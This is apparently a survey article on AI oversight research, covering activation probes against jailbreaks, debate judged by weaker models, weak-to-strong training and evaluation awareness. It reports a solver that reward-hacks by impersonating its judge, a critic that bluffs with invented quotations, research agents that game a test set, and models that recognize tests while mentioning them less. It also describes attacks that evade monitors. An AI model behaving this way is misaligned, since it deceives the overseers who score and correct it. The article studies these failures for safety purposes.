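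All of these tests probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The team first built an iterative search, in which an attacking model had up to ten turns and learned after each one whether it had got past the monitor and drawn a harmful answer. On 100 requests, this search did worse than repeating the first turn independently, so the team used a single rewrite per request for the main results. But independent repetition is a powerful attack, since a method that works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

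One failed search also doesn't show that feedback is useless. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built an attacking agent that can return to an earlier point in a conversation, edit the results of the target's tool calls and try another approach. They compared it with PAIR, the basis of the Gemini team's iterative search. With up to 256 queries for each of 100 harmful objectives, the agent succeeded on 84% and PAIR on 54%. The target was a different model, Reflection AI's Beam, and the test measured success against its existing defences. The figures therefore don't carry over to the Gemini probes, but they suggest that the Gemini team's search was far from the strongest available.

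### Breaking a result and repairing it

How often an assumption breaks a result is a separate question from how easily researchers can repair the result. In the Gemini study, long prompts overturned the claim that the linear probe detects attack requests, while red-team prompts weakened it. With the selected probe, the claim survived long prompts but was still much weaker on red-team prompts. Distribution shift was therefore the more serious problem for the linear probe, but red-team prompts were the more serious problem for the selected probe.

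One reason is that long prompts pose a stable problem for engineers, because the harmful text takes up a small part of each one. But an attacker can examine the repaired probe and change the attack. The Gemini study didn't test this kind of adaptation, because it used the same 431 red-team prompts for every probe design. Those prompts remained difficult even though nobody had adapted them to the new probes.

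The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the probes. Kramár and colleagues designed the new architectures to handle long prompts, and AlphaEvolve's search rewarded success on long-context attacks but not on jailbreaks. The training data for the main results contained no red-team prompts either. Some of the remaining misses may therefore be fixable with more effort. More training data alone is unlikely to be enough, though, because adaptive attacks have broken many earlier defences, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

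### Results from other developers

A linear probe did better in tests at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues tried it for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With its threshold set to block 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe was nearly as robust as separate language-model classifiers. It combined activations from every layer, while the Gemini probes read only one. The subject may also be easier, since fewer ordinary requests resemble requests for help with such weapons. But the exchanges were a fixed collection, so the test doesn't show how the probe would fare against people trying to get past it.

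Reflection AI's November 2026 study of Beam is the closest follow-up because Alfano and colleagues also tested one probe on both kinds of change. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation, which it updates with each token. They trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of text from long sessions in which Beam or another model worked as an agent, some over 200,000 tokens long. They set the thresholds so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data.

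The probe missed more harmful requests when the inputs were shorter. It missed 5.3% of those in the team's own test sessions but 21.3% of the isolated harmful requests in CyberSecEval, a public benchmark. It also flagged fewer harmless requests, 5.73% in the benchmark compared with 10.5% in the test sessions. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users, it flagged 0.56%. The probe became less accurate later in long conversations but remained better than the other detectors tested.

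The probe seemed to do much better against attacks. The security company Gray Swan had run an automated attacker against Beam, and 8.27% of its attempts succeeded. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attempts with the probe running, the ones it failed to flag made up only 0.56% of all attempts. The probe therefore missed about 7% of the successful attacks, close to the share of harmful text it missed in its ordinary test.

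Those attacks were not especially hard for the probe to detect, as one would expect from a non-adaptive test. The attacker had received feedback only from Beam, not from the probe. The result is still useful to a company that wants to stop attacks already in circulation.

The same data are less reassuring when counted by type of harmful behaviour instead of by attempt. Gray Swan's attacker tried 88 types and succeeded at least once on 77. With the probe running, 16 of those still had at least one successful attack that went unflagged. An attacker who found one such attack could keep using it until Reflection AI changed the probe or the model.

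## Debate judged by a weaker model

When a model works on problems that its overseers can't solve, nobody can label its answers as right or wrong. Debate is one proposal for supervising such a model. Two copies of the model argue for different answers to a question, each attacking the other's case, and a less capable judge (a person or a weaker model) decides which answer is right. The researchers who proposed debate in 2018 hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, which would let the judge reach answers it couldn't have found alone.

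"AI Safety via Debate" proposed debate as a way to train models, with a reward for convincing the judge. Most experiments skip the training and only prompt existing models to debate. The debaters can't learn what fools the particular judge, so these experiments leave out adversarial optimization. Several of the early experiments also left out the capability gap between the debaters and the judge.

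Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a model argues for one answer without an opponent. In many experiments they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that believes it equally often whether it is right or wrong will score 50%. Consultancy is therefore fairly easy to beat, and the judge's unaided accuracy is a more demanding baseline.

### Early results with a hidden text

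*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on reading comprehension. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. A tool confirmed which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help. For human judges, the figures were 88%, 78% and 60%.

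More persuasive debaters also made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. To increase persuasiveness, the researchers had a model write several arguments and kept the one that another model rated most convincing.

This experiment used judges that lacked information as a stand-in for judges that lacked ability. Khan and colleagues say the judges were otherwise as capable as the debaters, so a judge could do well by reading the right quotations. Quotations won't make up for a judge's inability to follow the mathematics in an argument.

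Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of disadvantage a judge can have, less ability and less information. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued on nine sets of questions before four judges, three of them weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every set. When the judges lacked an article that the debaters could read, all but the weakest, Gemma 7B, also did better with debate than when answering unaided. Giving the judges the article worked better than debate.

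The benefit of debate mostly disappeared when the debaters had no text that the judge lacked. On subjects such as mathematics and logic, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. The claim that a judge does better with a debate than alone therefore holds mainly for questions where the debaters have a text the judge lacks.

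The same study has a more encouraging result for debate. One comparison included only cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The judge believed a lone consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, the judge was much better at recognizing when the model had chosen the wrong answer, though slightly worse at recognizing when it had chosen the right one. This matters for training because a judge that approves whatever the model believes will reinforce the model's mistakes.

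### Two conditions for a critic to help

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reports a test in which the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The test used 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. In this version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution and defends it, another copy of that model says as critic whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the strong model defends its own solution without a critic. Neither version requires a model to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong, so this consultancy is harder to beat than the usual one.

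Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of cases deserving the verdict that get it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect", so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the problem for itself, in a sample of cases where its verdict was right. All figures are percentages except the gain, which is in percentage points.

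| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
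| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

Debate produced significant gains in three pairings of critic and judge and had no detectable effect in the other two. Elasky and colleagues found that it helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic was hardly any better than the judge at evaluating solutions. The judges also checked less when a critic was present, with the largest drop in the gpt-oss pairing.

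In the successful pairings, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right ones about as often as before. Almost all of this benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference to it.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the results don't show whether one of them would have been enough. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. The critic was free to agree with the solution and wasn't trained to win, so the study doesn't show what happens when a critic has learned to mislead the judge.

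But the table is evidence against the idea that a wider gap between judge and debater always makes debate worse. Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 percentage points fewer puzzles than its debater and still gained 14 points from the debate. The gpt-oss judge was only 9 points behind its debater and gained almost nothing. The puzzles were much harder for the judges than the programming problems were, which may explain part of this. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added a set of mathematics problems in June and described the pattern as a threshold in the judge's capability, above which debate helps.

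### Stronger debaters or weaker judges

A capability gap can widen because the debaters improve or because the judge gets worse, and the two may have different effects. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured them separately. They treated debate as a game between the judge and the debaters and gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess. If the debaters' rating is D and the judge's is J, then

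chance that the judge wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

With equal ratings, the judge wins half the time. If the debaters are 400 points ahead, the judge wins one game in eleven.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests truthfulness, more capable models were better judges but did no better as debaters against a judge. Two other sets of questions gave similar results. On a fourth, BoolQ, ability made little difference in either role. At least for the models tested, the judge's ability mattered more than how much more capable the debaters were than the judge.

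Engels and colleagues also calculated how well a chain of debates would work if each supervised model then supervised a somewhat stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, all the steps would succeed only 51.7% of the time, and less often for stronger systems. This projection from the fitted ratings assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

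Very weak judges may do better when the stronger models collaborate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared debate with a format in which two advisers look for the specific point behind their disagreement, and each can switch to the other's answer. The questions were difficult academic ones on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. Two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, averaged 62.1% with the collaborative format and 49.2% with debate. They averaged 57.0% when they only read each adviser's separate arguments, so debate seems to have made them worse at using the same advisers.

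For one pair of advisers, the researchers added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the three judges on each set of questions by how well they did alone. Collaboration beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Each average covers only three sets of questions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Collaboration seems to help the weakest judges because it leaves them few decisions to make. The advisers eventually agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their joint answer. Always accepting the answer of the better adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the collaborative format did. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest. If the advisers are dishonest, a judge that accepts any joint answer provides almost no oversight.

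### People changed their minds, and most AI judges did not

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human and AI judges on the same debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements before the debate and again after it. About half the human participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

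| Judge | Correct before debate (%) | Correct after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Of these changes, only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the drop for Gemma were statistically significant. People in a separate consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. That group started with more right answers than the debate group and so had fewer mistakes to correct, which means comparing the two changes probably overstates the advantage of debate.

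The same problem affects the comparison between people and AI judges. Before the debate, most of the models already knew most of the answers, while the people did worse than chance. Carro and colleagues partly addressed this by telling the models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, which brought their initial accuracy down to about 50%. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9%, both significant gains, but hardly changed that of the other three large models. However, a model that keeps a false belief after the debate may just be following its instructions.

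It is still hard to predict the effect of debate from the size of the capability gap. Carro and colleagues consider people and the small open-weight models to be the judges furthest below the debaters. People improved with debate, but none of the small models improved significantly. Perhaps people didn't know these topics but could follow an argument about them, while a model like Gemma 3 4B may struggle with the argument too. On the outcome scale, restoring the capability gap narrowed the claim that debate helps weaker judges. The claim holds for some judges that can evaluate what the debaters tell them.

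### Training models to win the debate

In all the debates above, the researchers prompted the debaters or selected their arguments, but did not train them to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that such training could make a judge more accurate. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, and the debaters could again read a text that the judge could not.

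*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) restored adversarial optimization without hiding a text from the judge. The Google DeepMind team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote a solution, a second copy wrote a critique, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged eight times whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge did not change during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

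In a comparison run, the same model trained without a critic, a common method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The solver soon began reward hacking by exploiting the judge. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver's reward kept rising while the share of problems it solved fell.

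With the critic present, the judge's verdicts continued to track the right answers for much longer, and the solver kept its accuracy after reaching its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. Debate thus recovered about 45% of the possible improvement:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important. Developers who use this method on problems without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training. But part of the delay in reward hacking may reflect slower learning, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Slower learning would not so easily explain the higher peak.

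### Why exploiting the judge is the default

These results depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic's answers grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues then set a limit of 50 to 150 words per critique, depending on the run, and penalised critiques that exceeded it. They think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers impose a restriction like this.

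The reward encourages critics to argue against correct solutions, because a critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. The standard prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but it rarely did so later, and it learned to complain about trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems. Critics prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

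Honest persuasion also seems hard to learn. In a separate experiment, the team trained critics using the right answers. The critics learned to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. This resembles the problem in Elasky and colleagues' unsuccessful pairings, where the judge did not make good use of the critic's output.

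Word limits address one known weakness of the judge, but a short critique can still exploit others. The team showed this by also widening the capability gap, turning off the judge's reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then won mostly by bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, an extra reply had made no difference in preliminary tests. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when the judge is weak and the debaters have learned to exploit it, which would explain why rebuttals seemed useless in the test by Elasky and colleagues.

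Models also learned exploitative strategies in other training experiments. Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work in which a critic learned to win with spurious objections, although the solver's accuracy still rose. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover–estimator debate, a variant designed to stop debaters from winning with arguments too convoluted to check. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no useful information, so a proof that honesty is the best strategy in a game doesn't guarantee that models trained on the game will learn to be honest.

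Testing under adversarial optimization also narrowed the claim that debate protects a weaker judge. The claim holds for mathematics problems with short critiques and a judge not much weaker than the solver. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, while the best solver trained through debate reached about 75%.

### People judging models far beyond them

A person supervising a model much more capable than any human would face a far larger capability gap than this. Kenton and colleagues warn that such a gap could produce different kinds of failure, partly because their judge and debaters had similar designs and training. They also note that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make a small gap between similar models realistic. Even then, someone has to decide whether to trust the first judge, and errors could build up from one generation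 to the next.

Studies of human judges give some reason for concern. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers gave them to the side accusing the real culprit as often as to the side accusing an innocent suspect. They had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be larger than for tricks chosen at random. On the other hand, nobody had trained the debaters to find what works best on people.

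*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations with a single AI adviser. When people weren't confident of the answer, the adviser was equally persuasive whether it argued for something true or false. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when the person was already confident of the truth. The study suggests that the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink as models become more persuasive. An opposing debater might restore some of that advantage, but people are unlikely to start out confident of the truth on questions beyond human ability.

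None of these studies trained debaters against human judges, so the human results leave out the kind of optimization that made the AI critic exploit its judge. The studies also used only questions that some people could already answer, because the researchers needed the right answers to score the judges. Researchers could narrow this gap by asking non-experts to judge debates between trained models on advanced mathematics with known answers. Open-ended work, such as choosing which experiment to run, would be harder to test, because experts may disagree about the right answer, and a persuasive wrong argument may be harder to expose than an error in a calculation.

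## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Debate tries to help a weak judge reach better verdicts. Another approach is to train a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels, even though some of them will be wrong. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when the strong model becomes more accurate than its supervisor. This can happen even though the training rewards the strong model for copying the supervisor. A large model has often already learned a lot about a task from its original training data, so the labels may only need to show it which task to do.

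In these experiments, a small model stands in for a human overseer and a larger one for an AI system more capable than people. Researchers train the small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, and the larger model (the student) trains on those labels. Another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The usual score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

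gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor classifies 60% of film reviews correctly, its student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6, or 60%, of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The score doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so if the ceiling were 62%, a student at 61.2% would also score 0.6.

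### OpenAI's 2023 result

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested the idea at OpenAI on models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest model took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The tasks were 22 sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, a set of chess puzzles, and reward modelling, or predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. Reward modelling is the most relevant to alignment because developers use reward models to train assistants.

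The students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On the language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. On reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10%. On chess, recovery was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size.

Burns and colleagues also tried several improvements, none of which worked on every task. The most successful was an extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. On the language tasks, with the largest gap between the two models, it raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. On reward modelling, the best combination reached 30% to 40%, but it used correct labels to decide when to stop training, which wouldn't be available for a task that nobody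 can check.

The paper gives two reasons the real problem may be harder, one of which is that human errors may be easier to imitate. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so a model trained on human labels might learn to answer as a person would, mistakes included. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did.

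The other difference is that the students' original training data already contained human-level answers, for example to simple science questions. A superhuman model may have abilities that no text demonstrates, and these could be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by testing an image model that had learned from unlabelled pictures, and it still did much better than its weak supervisor.

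### Supervisors labelling unfamiliar data

In the 2023 experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the data differs in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, the student ended up worse than its supervisor.

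They then tested natural changes, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations, product reviews by new reviewers, and harmlessness judgments from a supervisor trained on helpfulness preferences. The table shows the percentage of the gap recovered. The last two columns are for RAVEN, their proposed fix, in which the student learns how much to weight each of several weak supervisors.

| Task | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Familiar data, RAVEN | Unfamiliar data, RAVEN |
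|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 61 | 2 | 66 | 16 |
| Reviews (Llama models) | 31 | 11 | 44 | 75 |
| Reviews (Qwen models) | 53 | 30 | 72 | 86 |
| Harmlessness preferences | 23 | 22 | 53 | 59 |

The image result is by far the worst, and RAVEN improved it only slightly. The two image columns come from different datasets, so the corrupted photographs are a cleaner test of the shift. The text results are less reliable than they look. The accuracy gap for reviews was only about two to four percentage points, so small changes in accuracy move the score a lot. The students also had more training examples in the unfamiliar setting.

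Another repair is to discard labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's activations whether each label was correct. They trained it on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, then used it to select labels on other sets. In six of eight pairings of supervisor and student, students trained on the selected labels did at least as well as students trained on correct labels, within statistical error. The network was less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess, and training it requires correct labels for some related task.

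These experiments also show a weakness in the 2023 score. In one pairing, the supervisor answered 52.6% of the questions correctly, and the student answered 79.4% correctly before any training and 87.0% after training on correct labels. By the formula above, the untrained student would score 78% for gap recovered. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's accuracy, so their recovery figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's. A high score on the original measure is impressive only if the student couldn't do the task nearly as well before training.

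### Supervisors that make the student's mistakes

A student can correct its supervisor only where the two would make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this matters. Their measure of similarity starts from how often two models agree and subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

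Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were unrelated. If they actually match on 91%, a simplified version of the similarity measure gives (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of the 2023 language tasks. Students improved less when they were more similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this seems to reflect differences in accuracy, because the correlation shrank to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap. They caution that they haven't shown that similarity causes the smaller gains.

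On average, the students still beat their supervisors. Their accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the supervisors and 86.3% for students trained on correct labels. These averages give a recovery of 46%, close to the OpenAI result. The models in this study were openly available and had at most 9 billion parameters.

Similar mistakes may become a bigger problem over time. Among 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of about the same accuracy, so the trend may not hold between a weak supervisor and a much stronger student. It also does not show how similar human errors are to a model's. The study makes the first of OpenAI's two concerns more plausible, but it does not test a student that is good at imitating its supervisor.

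### Errors the supervisor can't see

An average score doesn't show which questions the student gets wrong. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for errors on questions that the student could answer but its supervisor could not. A weak model labelled the more harmless of two replies, and the student trained on those labels while also being given a second, conflicting goal. In one version, whenever the student leaned towards the harmful reply, training pushed it further that way. In another, the student also trained on examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

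They then took the questions that the student got right without the second goal and wrong with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these that only the student had the knowledge to answer. If the second goal causes 100 new errors and 40 are on such questions, the score is 40%. These errors appeared in almost every experiment, and their share grew with the capability gap. Having the weak model train a medium-sized one, which then trained the student, only partly reduced the problem.

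"Deception" is a strong word for this. A wider gap between student and supervisor leaves more questions that only the student can answer, so the score could rise even if the student's errors were random. The researchers also supplied the conflicting goal. But a supervisor can't correct errors it doesn't recognize, whether or not the student chooses where to make them. The finding doesn't contradict the claim about average accuracy, but it undermines something stronger that a reader might conclude, that a student which beats its supervisor is safe where the supervisor can't check.

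### Methods designed by AI agents

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion.

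The development task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, much like OpenAI's reward modelling. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five days, for about $18,000. The test data included examples from different sources than the training data, so the method worked under at least a moderate distribution shift.

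The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, changing only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap when checking mathematics answers and 47% when checking code, about twice the human result for code. The second method recovered 75% on mathematics but made results worse on code.

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and another set of chat preferences. The method improved the result by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method in its summary, but identifies it in the technical report as one that had recovered 78% in development. If the technical report is right, nobody has reported a test at production scale of the method that recovered 97%.

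### Shift, scale or overfitting?

The agents could overfit because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which made the test set a development set in practice. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others worked out the correct label for individual test questions by submitting both possible answers and seeing which one raised the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacks, but ordinary selection among many attempts could still have inflated the 97%.

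Overfitting to the chat questions can't explain everything, because it wouldn't help a method recover 94% on mathematics. The drop on code seems to come more from changing the task. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relied heavily on what the student could predict before training, and those predictions were much weaker for code than for mathematics. They don't give a similar explanation for the best method's smaller drop.

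The Sonnet 4 result is harder to interpret because the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. Wen and colleagues think the immediate cause of the failure was that the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they only asked the model to choose "A" or "B" without reasoning first. A better prompt might fix the problem, so the failure isn't good evidence that weak-to-strong training stops working in large models.

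A follow-up study makes it plausible that narrow tuning contributed to what went wrong with Sonnet 4. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods against ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. Methods tuned on several benchmarks also worked on an unseen benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods tuned on only one benchmark did not generalize. But these problems differ from learning from weak labels, so the study can't settle what happened with Sonnet 4.

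### How much of the 2023 claim stands

The central finding, that a strong model can learn to outperform the weaker model that labels its data, still holds at least when the data resembles what the weaker model was trained on and the strong model already has some ability at the task. Tests under distribution shift narrowed the claim that this happens in virtually every setting. Researchers now mostly try to explain the basic effect rather than dispute it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), for example, lists explanations based on the strong model's greater capacity, on training that discourages it from fitting every label, and on stopping training before it learns the weaker model's errors.

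Burns and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models, and later results give little reason to doubt this. Their claim that better methods could recover much more of the gap has held up well on small models, but not yet in Anthropic's one production test.

None of these studies tested adversarial optimization. Burns and colleagues asked whether a reward model trained on weak labels would still work once developers used it to train another model. That training would reward the second model for finding the reward model's errors, just as debate training rewarded the solver for finding its judge's errors. Anthropic's agents searched for better scores on a fixed test, which is a different kind of optimization pressure.

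The score also can't be computed on the problem the method is meant for, because calculating the gap recovered requires correct answers. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that nobody can directly measure generalization to a task that nobody can evaluate. They add that when agents optimize their research for human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Even with correct answers to check against, Anthropic's researchers hadn't predicted any of their agents' hacks.

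## Behavioural safety tests that the model may recognize as tests

Developers and outside testers check how a finished model behaves by sending it harmful requests or putting it in invented situations where lying, cheating or sabotage would benefit it. They report how often it misbehaves, assuming that it doesn't behave differently when it suspects a test.

People use "evaluation awareness" for three claims: that a model can tell a test from real use, that it says so (usually in the reasoning it writes before answering), and that it behaves differently as a result. Only a change in behaviour can overturn a published result, because the results would still be accurate if a model recognized every test but behaved the same.

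Models can get better at recognizing tests while mentioning them less. AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, and asked them after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Over the same two models, the rate of mentioning being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who had read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

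The link between recognizing tests and behaving differently also seems weak. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on up to 37 open-weight models. They compared how well the models detected tests, how much their behaviour changed and how easily researchers could control the change. Only one of 15 correlations between the experiments was significant.

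### How well models detect tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognize tests. Each model read transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the person seemed to need the output for a real task. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another.

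The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

Some of this may come from the choice of transcripts. All the models tended to rate real conversations with Claude as more natural than real conversations with other models. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real use, although it should have explained none. Li and colleagues also note that they measured only what models can do when asked. A model might never raise the question of whether it is being tested while working, or it might answer dishonestly.

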